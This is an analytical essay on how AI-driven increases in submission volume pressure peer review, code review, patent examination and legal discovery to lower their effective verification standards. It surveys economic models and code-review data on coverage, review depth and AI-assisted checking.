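# When machine-generated volume pushes institutions to lower their verification standards

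## What a verification standard is and how volume puts pressure on it

A verification standard is what an item must pass before an institution accepts it. A journal applies one to manuscripts, a software team to code changes, and a patent office to applications. Generative AI has made many such items easy to produce, while the number of people able to check them has grown slowly or not at all. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's essay *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026) lists fiction magazines, newspapers, courts and AI conferences among the places where submissions now arrive faster than staff can read them. These institutions may start to check less. They may also use AI to do the checking, which could restore the old standard or replace it with a different one under the same name.

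### Four kinds of checking

In peer review, experts who usually do not work for the journal assess a manuscript, and an editor decides whether to publish it. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), allows the editor to reject a manuscript without sending it out for review, and to accept or reject one against the reviewers' advice. Acceptance puts the work into the scientific record, where others cite it and build on it.

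In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a proposed change, often called a pull request, before it enters the shared code. According to Google's published account of its practice, a colleague must judge the change correct and comprehensible, an owner of that part of the code must approve it, and someone trained in the style of the programming language must sign off. One person often does all three. The author can then commit the change to the shared code.

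Discovery is the stage of a US civil lawsuit in which each side obtains documents from the other. The federal rule, reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 26*, lets a party demand material that is relevant, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. Lawyers for the side that holds the documents therefore sort them for relevance and privilege. Documents that pass go to the opponent, who may use them as evidence.

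In safety auditing, staff of an AI company or outside evaluators test a model before the company releases it or gives it wider powers. Much of this work is capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something dangerous or consequential, such as help with a cyberattack. If the results are satisfactory, the company can release the model, sometimes only with added safeguards.

### The parts of a standard

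A verification standard has four parts. *Coverage* is the share of items that receive a given kind of check. *Review depth* is how closely a reviewer examines one item, which researchers often measure in minutes or comments. The *acceptance threshold* is how good a checked item must appear for the institution to accept it. The *checker* is whoever or whatever examines the item. At Google, coverage of code changes is nearly complete and the checker is another engineer. The threshold is deliberately modest, in that reviewers should approve a change that improves the codebase even if it isn't perfect.

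The *written standard* is what the rules require, and the *effective standard* is what reviewers do in practice. The effective standard can fall even when the rules don't change. The clearest measurement of this comes from US patent examination, well before generative AI. The Patent Office gives examiners a set number of hours per application, and that number shrinks as they are promoted. For applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, it drops from 45.1 hours at pay grade GS-7 to 23.4 hours at GS-14. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through their promotions. The legal test for a patent was the same at every grade. Yet as the hours fell by about half, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, made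 fewer rejections for obviousness (which are especially slow to write), and raised their grant rates by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. The additional patents also looked weaker, judging by how often owners renewed them and later patents cited them. The most senior examiners work with less supervision, which might explain part of the rise, but promotions at lower grades cut hours without changing supervision.

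The errors tended towards leniency because the patent office must presume that an application is patentable, so an examiner who finds no reason to refuse it has to grant it. Less thorough examination therefore lowered the threshold in effect. Code review at Google has the opposite default, since a change stays out until somebody approves it. Even a hurried reviewer has to approve a bad change for it to get in, so less thorough review would probably show up as quick approvals.

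Some written standards are also flexible, so the effective standard can drop a long way before anyone breaks a rule. The proportionality clause in Rule 26 lets a court accept a less exhaustive search when a fuller one would cost too much for the case. *Managing Discovery of Electronic Information* (Hedges, Rothstein and Wiggins, 2019), a guide for federal judges, suggests ways to manage smaller cases in which the cost of electronic discovery could hinder a decision on the merits.

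### Five responses to overload

Review keeps pace as long as the number of items (V) multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs (L) stays within the reviewer time available (C). Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this as V × L ≤ C. Hiring reviewers raises C, but finding trained people takes time. An institution that cannot hire fast enough has five options, which it can combine.

An institution can refuse submissions or charge for them. The magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to new stories in 2023 when machine-written ones flooded in, and reopened later. In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv stopped taking computer-science survey papers that had not already passed peer review, which moved the work of checking them to journals and conferences. Patent offices have long used fees. Naito notes that the European Patent Office charges for every claim beyond the fifteenth, and that after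 it introduced such fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the breadth of their protection. These measures don't lower the standard for what gets in, but they can keep out careful people as well as careless ones. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that requiring researchers to get an endorsement before posting a paper reduces abuse but also raises barriers for independent scholars and newcomers to a field.

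The institution can let the queue grow. This also keeps the standard where it was, but submitters wait longer. If 200 items arrive each week and reviewers finish 100, an item that arrives after ten weeks will wait about ten more, and the wait lengthens for as long as arrivals exceed capacity. The institution still has to choose among the other responses eventually.

An institution can review each item in less depth, which lowers the standard, as happened with the patent examiners. This is hard to see from outside because no one has to announce it or even decide on it.

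An institution that receives more items than it can fully check may check only some of them. Whether that lowers the standard depends on what happens to the rest. If an editor rejects half the manuscripts without sending them to reviewers, the accepted papers have still all had the full check. A software team that merges half its pull requests unread has cut its coverage. Institutions often choose which items to examine fully by sorting them first, a process called *triage*, so the quality of the sorting matters a great deal.

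Finally, an institution can hand checking to machines. In AI-assisted checking, an AI system does some or all of the examining, and a human may or may not make the final decision. Schneier and Sanders cite courts that use AI to triage filings and employers that use it to screen applications. The practice is older than chatbots. A 2017 guide from the Federal Judicial Center describes technology-assisted review, a family of labor-saving techniques for finding the documents that a party must produce. Automation may allow every item to be checked, and it may make the examination more or less thorough. Only measurement can show whether the standard has fallen.

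### A worked example

Suppose one item in ten is defective, and reviewers who spend *t* minutes on a defective item find the defect with probability 1 − e^(−t/20). They find about 78 percent of defects if they spend 30 minutes on each item and about 53 percent if they spend 15. Halving the time loses less than half of the detections because the early minutes are the most productive. The reviewers have 3,000 minutes in all. They reject each item in which they find a defect and accept the rest.

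| Use of the 3,000 minutes | Defective items | Defects that escape | Defective share of accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 30 minutes each | 10 | 2.2 | 2.4% |
| 200 items, 15 minutes each | 20 | 9.4 | 5.0% |
| 200 items, a random half get 30 minutes, the rest none | 20 | 12.2 | 6.4% |
| 200 items, a sorted half containing 80% of the defects gets 30 minutes, the rest none | 20 | 7.6 | 4.0% |

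Part of the increase would happen even if the standard stayed the same. If the institution doubled its reviewing time along with the volume, 4.5 defects would escape because twice as many came in. The other five or so in the second row come from the loss of depth. The number of defects that escape is therefore a poor guide to the standard unless one also knows how many arrived.

Spreading the time evenly beats checking a random half here, but the ranking depends on the curve. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand an item before they can find any faults, as may well be true of a long proof or an unfamiliar program. A fifteen-minute review then leaves five minutes for finding faults. Under this assumption, spreading the time evenly lets 15.6 defects through, while fully reviewing a random half lets 13.7 through. Triage can also change the ranking: on the original curve, it beats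 spreading the time evenly if the half selected for review contains more than about 68 percent of the defects. The curve's exponential form is a simplifying assumption, and the patent study supports only the weaker claim that reviewers with less time check less thoroughly.

### The signal that effort used to carry

The example assumes that the share of defective items stays at one in ten, but that share may rise as items become easier to produce. Writing a plausible paper used to take time and skill, so plausibility was itself some evidence of care. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) describes that effort as a rough filter, which AI has weakened without making verification easier to the same degree.

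Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found the loss in data on 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They used word patterns in abstracts to identify papers probably written with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among the other papers, but a lower chance among the LLM-assisted ones. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. The method cannot establish cause, and it probably misses authors who edit the machine's text heavily. The models of that period were also much weaker than today's, so the present size of the effect is uncertain.

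Job applications became less informative in a similar way. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com. Before LLMs spread, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by $26, and tailored proposals predicted successful work. Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Code reviewers have begun to look for evidence that is harder to fake. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), the most common way to handle a suspected drive-by contribution was to ask the contributor to show that they understood the change before any review began.

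When polish stops being a signal of quality, more defects can escape in two ways. If the share of defective items rises to one in five, checking 200 items for fifteen minutes each misses 18.9 defects, compared with 2.2 at the start. An editor who used to triage by polish is also now sorting closer to random, which moves the number of escaped defects in the table from 7.6 towards 12.2. Kusumegi and colleagues expect some editors to fall back on authors' reputations and institutions, which would make the acceptance threshold depend on who wrote a paper.

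Formal models differ on whether making work easier to produce must lower its quality. In *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), easier production lets weaker researchers imitate stronger ones more readily. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) distinguishes polishing a paper from carrying out the research. Easier polishing draws authors' time away from substance, while making the research easier to carry out has the opposite effect.

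### Telling restoration from replacement

When an institution brings in AI-assisted checking, the change counts as *restoration* if the new check catches the same kinds of error as the old one, at least as often, and someone is still accountable for the result. It counts as *replacement* if the check keeps its name but tests something else, or if nobody has shown that it is equivalent to the old one. Anyone who claims restoration therefore has to show that equivalence.

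The most important measure is the detection rate for each kind of error, with the old and new checks applied to the same items. An overall rate can hide a decline in detecting one kind. Suppose eight of ten defective code changes contain coding slips and the other two contain design faults. A human review that finds 78 percent of each kind catches 7.8 on average. An AI review that finds 98 percent of the slips and 40 percent of the design faults catches 8.6, even though it finds only about half as many design faults as the human review. False alarms also need to be counted, because a check could catch every error by rejecting everything.

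Measuring such rates requires knowing where the errors are. Naito proposes regular audits with seeded errors, which the institution plants on purpose. Later events such as retractions, reversed decisions and bugs found in use also reveal errors, but slowly and incompletely. The test items should include faults typical of machine-written work, such as invented citations and code that does not match the described method, because an AI reviewer could be good at catching human authors' errors and still miss these.

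The baseline for the comparison should also be the effective standard from before the volume rose. In the worked example, the detection rate was 78 percent before the rise and falls to 53 percent when overloaded reviewers have fifteen minutes per item. An AI check that detects 65 percent would improve on the overloaded reviewers, and an institution might sensibly adopt it, but it would not restore the old standard.

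Detection rates don't measure the other things the old check did. Google reports that it values code review less for catching bugs than for checking that other engineers can understand a change and maintain it later. An AI reviewer could find every bug and still approve code that no engineer had understood. Researchers could measure understanding directly by asking the author's colleagues to explain or modify changes that passed under the old and new systems.

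Accountability is the hardest of these to judge from records, because a human signature may reflect careful review or almost none. Naito argues that a person who approves work because an unverified AI verifier passed it certifies something that no one has reviewed. Useful evidence would include how long the signatory spends on each item, how often they disagree with the AI's verdict, and how many planted errors they catch after the AI has missed them.

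## Economic models of cheap production and scarce checking

Comparing an old check with a new one on the same items leaves out how people respond to the change. Authors choose what to submit, reviewers choose whether to help, and editors choose where to use that help. Several economists have recently modelled these choices, mostly for journals. They mainly ask whether even a well-run institution can keep its standard when producing work becomes easy but having humans check it does not.

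### An editor who cannot see quality

Peter Achim's *The Verification Bottleneck* reaches a pessimistic conclusion. In its model, researchers know the quality of their own work, but the editor does not. The editor can see each paper's *scope*, which is how much the researcher chose to attempt in it. To establish as much knowledge as possible, the editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Reviewers are volunteers who give more time when they expect each hour to establish more knowledge.

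In the version of the model with explicit formulas, the value that a review is expected to establish is

v = π(1 − e^(−λr))

where v is the *verified value*, π is the probability that the paper's idea is sound, r is the depth of review, and λ is the rate at which deeper review turns up decisive evidence for a sound idea. If λ = 1, a review of depth 1 confirms 63 percent of sound ideas and a review of depth 2 confirms 86 percent. No amount of review confirms an unsound one. The planned reviewer time is scope multiplied by depth, so a broader paper takes longer to examine equally well.

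For example, an editor might have 2 units of reviewer time for two papers of equal scope, a strong one with π = 0.6 and a weak one with π = 0.2. Assume that λ is 1 and reviewers never stop early. An editor who could tell the papers apart would divide the time so that a little more would add the same value on either paper. The strong paper would get about 1.55 units and the weak one 0.45, for a total yield of 0.545. Giving each paper 1 unit would yield only 0.506.

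The editor cannot see quality, so she relies on authors to sort themselves. Achim assumes that researchers value what review establishes about their work, so deep review is a reward. Under the best division of review time, a researcher with a weak paper would gain 0.085 by passing it off as strong. Only the cost of producing what the editor demands of a strong paper prevents this. Suppose AI reduces that cost to 0.04. The editor can then make imitation less attractive by reviewing strong work less and weak work more, and her best option is a depth of 1.27 for the strong paper and 0.73 for the weak one. This under-checks the strong paper and over-checks the weak one, since additional time would yield value at a rate of 0.17 per unit on the strong paper and 0.10 on the weak one. If imitation costs nothing, she has to review both to the same depth.

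| Situation | Reviewer time | Depth, strong paper | Depth, weak paper | Verified value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation costs more than 0.085 | 2 | 1.55 | 0.45 | 0.545 |
| Imitation costs 0.04 | 2 | 1.27 | 0.73 | 0.535 |
| Imitation is free | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.506 |
| Imitation is free and reviewers adjust their time | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.490 |

The example assumes that the extra work demanded of strong authors takes reviewers no time to check. In the full model, checking it does take time. Otherwise, the editor might keep raising her demands, asking for more experiments or a broader study, until imitation became difficult again. Achim proves that keeping any fixed difference in treatment between strong and weak papers eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows. In one case he computes, the editor first demands more scope from strong researchers, then narrows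 the difference between the two assignments, and finally gives everyone the same one.

The last row of the table adds the reviewers' response. They weigh the burden of reviewing against the average value that a unit of their time establishes. If the total burden of supplying T units is T²/2, they settle where T² = φV, where V is the total verified value and φ is the weight they put on contributing to science. With φ at about 7.34, they supply 2 units when the editor can sort the papers. When she can't, each unit establishes less value, and they cut back to about 1.90 units. The yield drops to about 0.490. Of the total loss of 0.055, 0.039 comes from poor allocation and 0.016 from reviewers supplying less time.

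None of this happens if the editor can observe quality. Weak researchers then have nothing to gain from imitation, and cheaper production can only encourage more research. Achim shows that verified knowledge and reviewer time both rise or stay level in that case. The decline therefore comes from lost information, such as when polished writing stops being a sign of quality. It occurs even though the number of papers is the same in every row of the table. Average review depth is also the same in the first three rows, so a journal that tracked only the average would miss most of the loss.

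The theorem has limits that the example does not show. It applies only once producing a paper takes little enough effort, and it proves that such a threshold exists without locating it. The decline can also level off once the editor treats everyone alike. Total welfare could rise even if verified knowledge falls, because the effort authors save when papers are easier to write could outweigh the loss.

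### Models in which volume does the damage

*Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) models how many papers are submitted to an elite journal that can publish a fixed share of the field's papers. Authors have a rough idea of how good their work is, and they submit when the reward for publication, multiplied by their chance of acceptance, exceeds the cost of submitting. If publication is worth five times that cost, everyone with more than a 20 percent chance submits. If the cost halves, the threshold falls to 10 percent.

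The additional submissions, which are unlikely to be accepted, take up reviewers' time. Editors must ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less accurate ones, and either way the reviews become noisier. Noisier reviews give weaker papers a better chance relative to strong ones, which attracts more weak submissions. Because the journal publishes a fixed number of papers, its acceptance rate falls while its checking gets worse, even though many people would read a falling rate as a sign of a rising standard. In the model, the review score needed for acceptance could go up or down, and so could the quality of published papers.

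Bergstrom and Gross think the cycle is unlikely to continue until every author submits every paper. But they expect it to prolong the effects of a temporary surge, because poor reviewing during the busy period keeps attracting submissions afterwards. In an interview with the University of Washington, they said that peer review would not suddenly collapse. Their biggest worry was that editors who could not find reviewers would turn to machine review.

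*AI and Publication Commons* (Atasu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. When AI makes papers easier to write, a top journal receives more submissions, the congestion makes its reviews less accurate, and publication there becomes less valuable as errors increase. If the journal can see who used AI, it can reach the best possible outcome by charging submission fees that depend on AI use and paying its reviewers. If it can't, Atasu proposes two tracks, one with AI-assisted review. Researchers who used AI choose that track because its noisier reviews may suit them, while others stay in the more prestigious one. This recovers much of the lost value, but the journal then openly has two verification standards.

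In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, more junk submissions lengthen the wait at a journal with fixed capacity, and the delay leads some genuine authors to stop submitting. Those who remain are more capable on average, but their total output falls. A journal that looked only at the quality of its genuine submissions could therefore conclude that things were improving.

These models assume that reviewers examine every paper they receive, though less accurately. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a general workflow in which people check an AI system's outputs, and shows how congestion can also reduce the share they check. Each check delays the tasks waiting behind it, so a check causes more total delay when the queue is longer, and reviewers examine fewer outputs. They cut back less where an undetected error would do a lot of harm or where review is good at finding errors. An overloaded institution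 that behaved this way would relax its checks first on items that seemed harmless.

AI may not increase the number of papers at all. The economics blog paulgp points out that researchers who save time with AI might take more leisure, put more work into each paper, or try more ideas and write up only the best. Any of these would weaken the congestion models but not Achim's, which depends on the cost of imitation rather than the number of papers.

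### When reviewers use AI too

In *Buying the Right to Monitor*, Hakobyan (2026) models reviewers who can read a paper, decline to review it, or accept the invitation and submit a machine-written report. Suppose a reviewer gains 1 from being seen to review, loses 0.4 to deadlines and administration by accepting, and loses between 0 and 1 to the effort of reading, with that effort spread evenly across reviewers. Without AI, the 60 percent of reviewers whose reading effort is below 0.6 accept, and they all read. Once a machine report earns 0.4 of the credit of a real one, faking a review becomes as good as declining. Everyone in the model then accepts, but only 60 percent read. If the machine report earns 0.7 of the credit, the share who read falls to 30 percent.

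The sudden collapse in effort that Hakobyan describes at the threshold is a drop in the average, caused by newcomers who don't read joining the reviewers who still do. The total amount of reading declines only as machine reports become more convincing. Meanwhile, the editor sees more willing reviewers and more reports, and could easily mistake this for a recovery.

In the model, the editor should accept fewer papers before the threshold. After it, she should accept more and spend money on detecting machine reports. Detection restores some real reviewing, but careful reviewers are also the ones who respond to polish, so authors go back to competing over presentation. The higher acceptance rate compensates them, which is necessary because reforms in the model must not leave authors worse off. A journal that put its readers first might keep the detection without accepting more papers.

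Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, asks whether a journal that has an AI assessment of a manuscript should show it to its reviewers. The assessment may help each reviewer but also make their reviews more alike. Suppose two independent reviewers each find a certain flaw half the time, so that at least one finds it 75 percent of the time. Suppose the AI assessment raises a reviewer's rate to 60 percent, but two reviewers who both see it find and miss the same flaws. Showing the assessment to both reviewers then lowers the chance that at least one finds the flaw to 60 percent, while showing it to only one raises that chance to 80 percent. Real reviewers would overlap less than this, and Gans finds that the best policy depends on how the assessment changes reviewers' effort and the questions they investigate.

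The concern about overlap has some support. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0 percent of the points they raised, compared with 3.1 percent for pairs of humans. But if reviewers already consult similar AI tools in private, the journal may gain from supplying its own AI assessment. Withholding it until the reviews are in doesn't fully preserve independence, because reviewers who know what it will cover may leave those questions to the AI.

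### Verification as the limit on automation

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument from journals to the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task, which computing power drives down, with the cost of verifying the result. They write the verification cost as c = w × t/S, where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the truth about the result emerges, and S is the expert's experience. A compiler reveals some programming errors in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to prove good or bad. Experience shortens the effective wait, but experienced people also earn higher wages, which can outweigh the time saved.

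In this framework, a task is safe to automate if a machine does it for less than a human would and checking the result costs a human less than the check is worth. Many tasks will meet only the first condition, but firms may automate them anyway because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. Expert checkers also become scarcer over time as AI takes over the junior work that used to train them. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI does not solve the problem, because systems that share blind spots produce false confidence.

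Part of the scarcity follows from the model's definitions. Once a check can be written down and measured, as with a unit test for software, the model counts it as execution rather than verification, so verification is by definition the checking that machines can't do. The framework therefore shows that unmeasured checking will be scarce, but not how much of a given institution's checking is unmeasured. Its summary measure is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that humans can verify cheaply. This measure can be zero even when nobody can verify any of the machines' work, as would happen if machines could do half of all tasks and humans could verify only the other half.

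### Fees, quotas and lotteries

If easier production removes a burden that used to sort authors, an institution can try to impose a new one. In the two-paper example, suppose imitation is free and the editor charges extra for the deeper review. The weak paper's author gains 0.085 from deeper review, and the strong paper's author gains 0.255. Any extra charge between those amounts restores the original sorting and the yield of 0.545. A flat fee on both papers would not help, because it would not change the difference between the two review options. *The Verification Bottleneck* derives this result for two types of researcher whose gains differ only because their work differs.

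Actual submission fees look little like that. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, surveyed 500 economics journals in July 2026 and found that 113 charge for submission, including 68 percent of the top 50 but only 2 percent of the bottom 50. As Achim notes, journal fees are typically flat. Waiting for a decision also deters submissions, and in Fourie's model the fee only adds the deterrence that the wait does not provide. Since rejected papers move down the ranking, a fee at one journal may just shift the work to referees elsewhere. It reduces the total refereeing burden only if authors give up, try fewer journals, or move to journals that ask for fewer reports.

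Economists disagree about how far fees can solve the problem. According to Achim, a paper by Lopez-Lira and Seyfi shows that well-chosen fees can prevent the welfare losses from a flood of AI submissions. Gans summarizes Scott Cunningham's argument that journals will have to charge more because their space is fixed and editors will struggle to tell good papers from bad. Bergstrom and Gross object that fees are more likely to select authors whose institutions can pay. They also suspect that if only one journal raised its submission costs, it would lose its best authors to rivals, which would explain why submission is usually cheap.

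A submission quota screens papers without charging authors. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, points out that authors with a limited number of submissions will send their best manuscripts, so the journal benefits from what they know about their own work. Lawford derives a condition under which quotas give reviewers better papers on average than a common fee that produces the same workload. When manuscripts are abundant, such a fee can price some authors out. A quota's weakness is that it uses only each author's ranking of their own work, so someone with five excellent papers gets no more slots than someone with five poor ones.

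*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models a lottery that removes some papers before review, using no information about them. If reviewers' accuracy depends strongly enough on their workload, better decisions on the remaining papers more than make up for the good ones lost at random. Editors can usually do better than chance. In simulations by Bergstrom and Gross, rejecting some papers without review benefits authors, readers and reviewers when there is a single journal. Journals that share reviewers have a weaker incentive to reject papers this way, because each gets the full benefit of a review while the others bear part of the burden on reviewers.

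*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes screening submissions in stages. Authors sort short summaries of one another's papers, and an AI gate removes a fifth of submissions. In its model, a gate as reliable as one full review would wrongly remove only 0.3 percent of the papers in the top 0.5 percent. The model leaves out authors who game the system and papers written with little effort, two of the most likely results of making papers easy to generate.

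### Assumptions behind the results

Achim's withdrawal effect depends on reviewers caring about the scientific value of an average hour of reviewing. A survey he cites offers some evidence that they do, since people named a manuscript's expected contribution to its field among their main reasons for agreeing to review. He also cites experiments in which reviewers responded to money and social rewards, so scientific value isn't their only motive. The model further assumes that reviewers decide how much time to give before knowing what they will read. Reviewers who know something about a paper when invited can favour promising work, which would do some of the editor's sorting. Salaried checkers, such as patent examiners and company engineers, cannot withdraw in the same way, so for them the example would stop at 0.506 instead of 0.490.

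The model also assumes that technology which makes papers easier to write does not make them easier to review. AI-assisted checking most directly challenges this assumption. In the example, if tools made each unit of reviewer time only about 14 percent more productive, the total would return to 0.545 even with both papers treated alike, and reviewers would again supply 2 units. Strong papers would still be checked less thoroughly than under the old standard. Reviewers originally confirmed 79 percent of sound ideas in strong papers and 36 percent in weak ones, whereas now they would confirm 68 percent in both.

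The editor in Achim's model cares only about verified knowledge and chooses the best rule. Real editors may also want citations, revenue or speed. A worse editor does not necessarily make the decline steeper. An editor who had always treated both papers alike would have been getting 0.506 from the start, so she would lose nothing when imitation became easier. In the model, losses are largest at institutions that used to sort well by visible effort.

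The assumption that authors want deep review may be the hardest to carry over to other settings. It makes sense where sound ideas gain recognition through review. But a patent applicant, who starts with the presumption in their favour, would usually prefer a quick look. Checking weak applications more closely would then give applicants another reason to pass them off as strong, which reverses the logic of over-checking. The formula also measures only the loss from sound ideas that nobody confirms. It omits unsound work that passes, which may worry courts and safety auditors more.

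### What records could show

The models make different predictions, and several can be tested with data that institutions already hold.

| Model | What the records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Verification Bottleneck* | The difference in review depth between strong and weak work narrows, and reviewers give less time, even where submissions are flat | Reviewing declines only where submissions have risen |
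| Bergstrom and Gross | More long-shot submissions and noisier reviews, which persist after a temporary surge | Submissions rise while reviews stay equally accurate |
| *Certification under Cheap Generation* | Longer delays, with genuine authors moving elsewhere | Delays grow and the same authors keep submitting |
| *Queue & AI* | Coverage falls as queues lengthen, least where errors are costly | Coverage stays constant as queues lengthen |
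| Hakobyan | More reviewers accept invitations, but their reports predict quality less well | More reviewers accept and their reports stay as informative |
| Gans | Reviewers who see the same AI assessment disagree less than those who do not | Sharing the assessment leaves disagreement unchanged |

Gans's prediction is the easiest to test properly, because a journal can decide at random who receives the assessment and compare how much reviewers disagree, without knowing which papers were good. Lower disagreement alone would not prove that the reviews had become worse, since reviewers might also agree more if they had become more accurate.

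Invitation records can help to separate Achim's account from Hakobyan's. If reviewers withdraw because their time establishes less, fewer should accept invitations, but if they can fake a report, more should. Recruiting reviewers was already getting harder long before generative AI. At six ecology and evolution journals whose figures Achim cites, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56 percent in 2003 to 37 percent in 2015. A continued decline would therefore prove little, and a change in its pace after 2022 would be more informative. The total time reviewers give also depends on how many people editors invite, so the supply of reviews can grow even when the acceptance rate is low.

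## Code review records: what happened when output doubled

The models predict that overloaded reviewers will examine fewer items or examine each one less closely. Software teams are a good place to test this, because their tools log who proposed each change, who approved it and what they wrote about it. At one company, researchers could use those logs to study a deliberate attempt to double output.

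### The company and its target

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied an unnamed mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged each month by using AI. The company paid for the coding tools and put no limit on their use. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, with logs of who used the AI tools and how much.

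The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so output did double. Some of that growth might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's part, the researchers used a *staggered difference-in-differences* design, which compares each developer with their own past and then removes whatever happened to their colleagues at the same time. Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests in the month before first using AI and 30 in the month after, while colleagues whose AI use has not changed go from 20 to 24. The developer's output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.2. The design credits AI with the ratio, 1.25, or a gain of 25 percent. It is "staggered" because developers started at different times, which helps to separate the effect of starting from events that affected the whole company in one month. The basic equation is

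log(y) = a + m + βA + e

where y is the number of pull requests a developer opens in a month, a is a constant for that developer, m is a constant for that month, A is 1 if the developer uses AI that month and 0 if not, and e is unexplained variation. The effect of AI is β.

In the researchers' preferred analysis, output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with heavier use, reaching 1.46 times the old level by April 2026. The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, and productive people may use AI more. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not yet started, put the average gain at 14 and 18 percent, but neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

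The extra pull requests seem to contain real work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers didn't meet the target by splitting their changes into smaller pieces. Additional working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

This design measures only output. The company changed its code review process for everyone at about the same time, so the review figures are before-and-after comparisons, and something other than the rise in volume could have contributed to them.

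### Fewer human reviews and more silent ones

By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled. Humans reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI tools reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent.

Human reviews also became less substantive. He et al. distinguish reviews in which a person wrote a comment from silent approvals, in which the person only approved. Commented reviews fell from about 39 to 21 percent of pull requests, while silent approvals stayed near 50 percent. Nearly all the lost coverage therefore came from reviews with written comments, which are some evidence that the reviewer thought about the change.

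People reviewed more in total, which these shares don't show. Applying the shares to a month that starts with 100 pull requests and ends with 310 gives roughly the following.

| What a human did | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Approved silently | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Nothing on record | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

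Commented reviews grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The company appears to have had a nearly fixed amount of close human review per person. As volume grew, the rest of the work went to quick approvals or to machines.

Human reviewers commented on about 44 percent of the pull requests they reviewed at the start and 31 percent at the end, even though the typical change had become much longer. An approval without comments does not prove that nobody read the change, since the reviewer may have read it carefully and found nothing to add, or an AI tool may already have raised the obvious points.

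Waiting times show that people had not learned to review faster. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this figure then fell. For merged pull requests that received a human review with comments, the equivalent figure was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall wait shortened because fewer pull requests received such a review. Late in the period, the company also changed its written standard when it began approving some pull requests automatically after an AI review. The growth in silent approvals had lowered only the standard applied in practice.

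Reviewers do not seem to have reviewed AI-written code less closely than other code. He et al. compared pull requests the company had labelled AI-authored with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones were as likely to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments, and took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merge. Checking declined across the company's code in general, though by the end about 90 percent of its pull requests were labelled AI-authored.

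### The open-source record

One company with an ambitious target may be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports similar measurements from 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. The paper, which proposes testing whether developers understand their own systems, compares early 2024, before coding agents, with October 2025 to June 2026.

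Review coverage barely changed for ordinary pull requests with no detectable AI involvement. Humans other than the author reviewed 77 percent of them in January 2024 and 79 percent in June 2026. For pull requests with traces of AI, the figure in June 2026 was 71 percent. This gap disappears when the researchers weight projects by number of regular contributors instead of volume of pull requests, so a few very active projects probably cause it.

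The large fall in coverage came from 42 accounts that submit pull requests in bulk, which Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 and 20 percent in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from 5 to 15 percent. But in repositories that stayed active throughout, humans reviewed 44 percent of these accounts' merged pull requests in June 2026. Much of the apparent decline therefore reflects a change in which projects the accounts submitted to.

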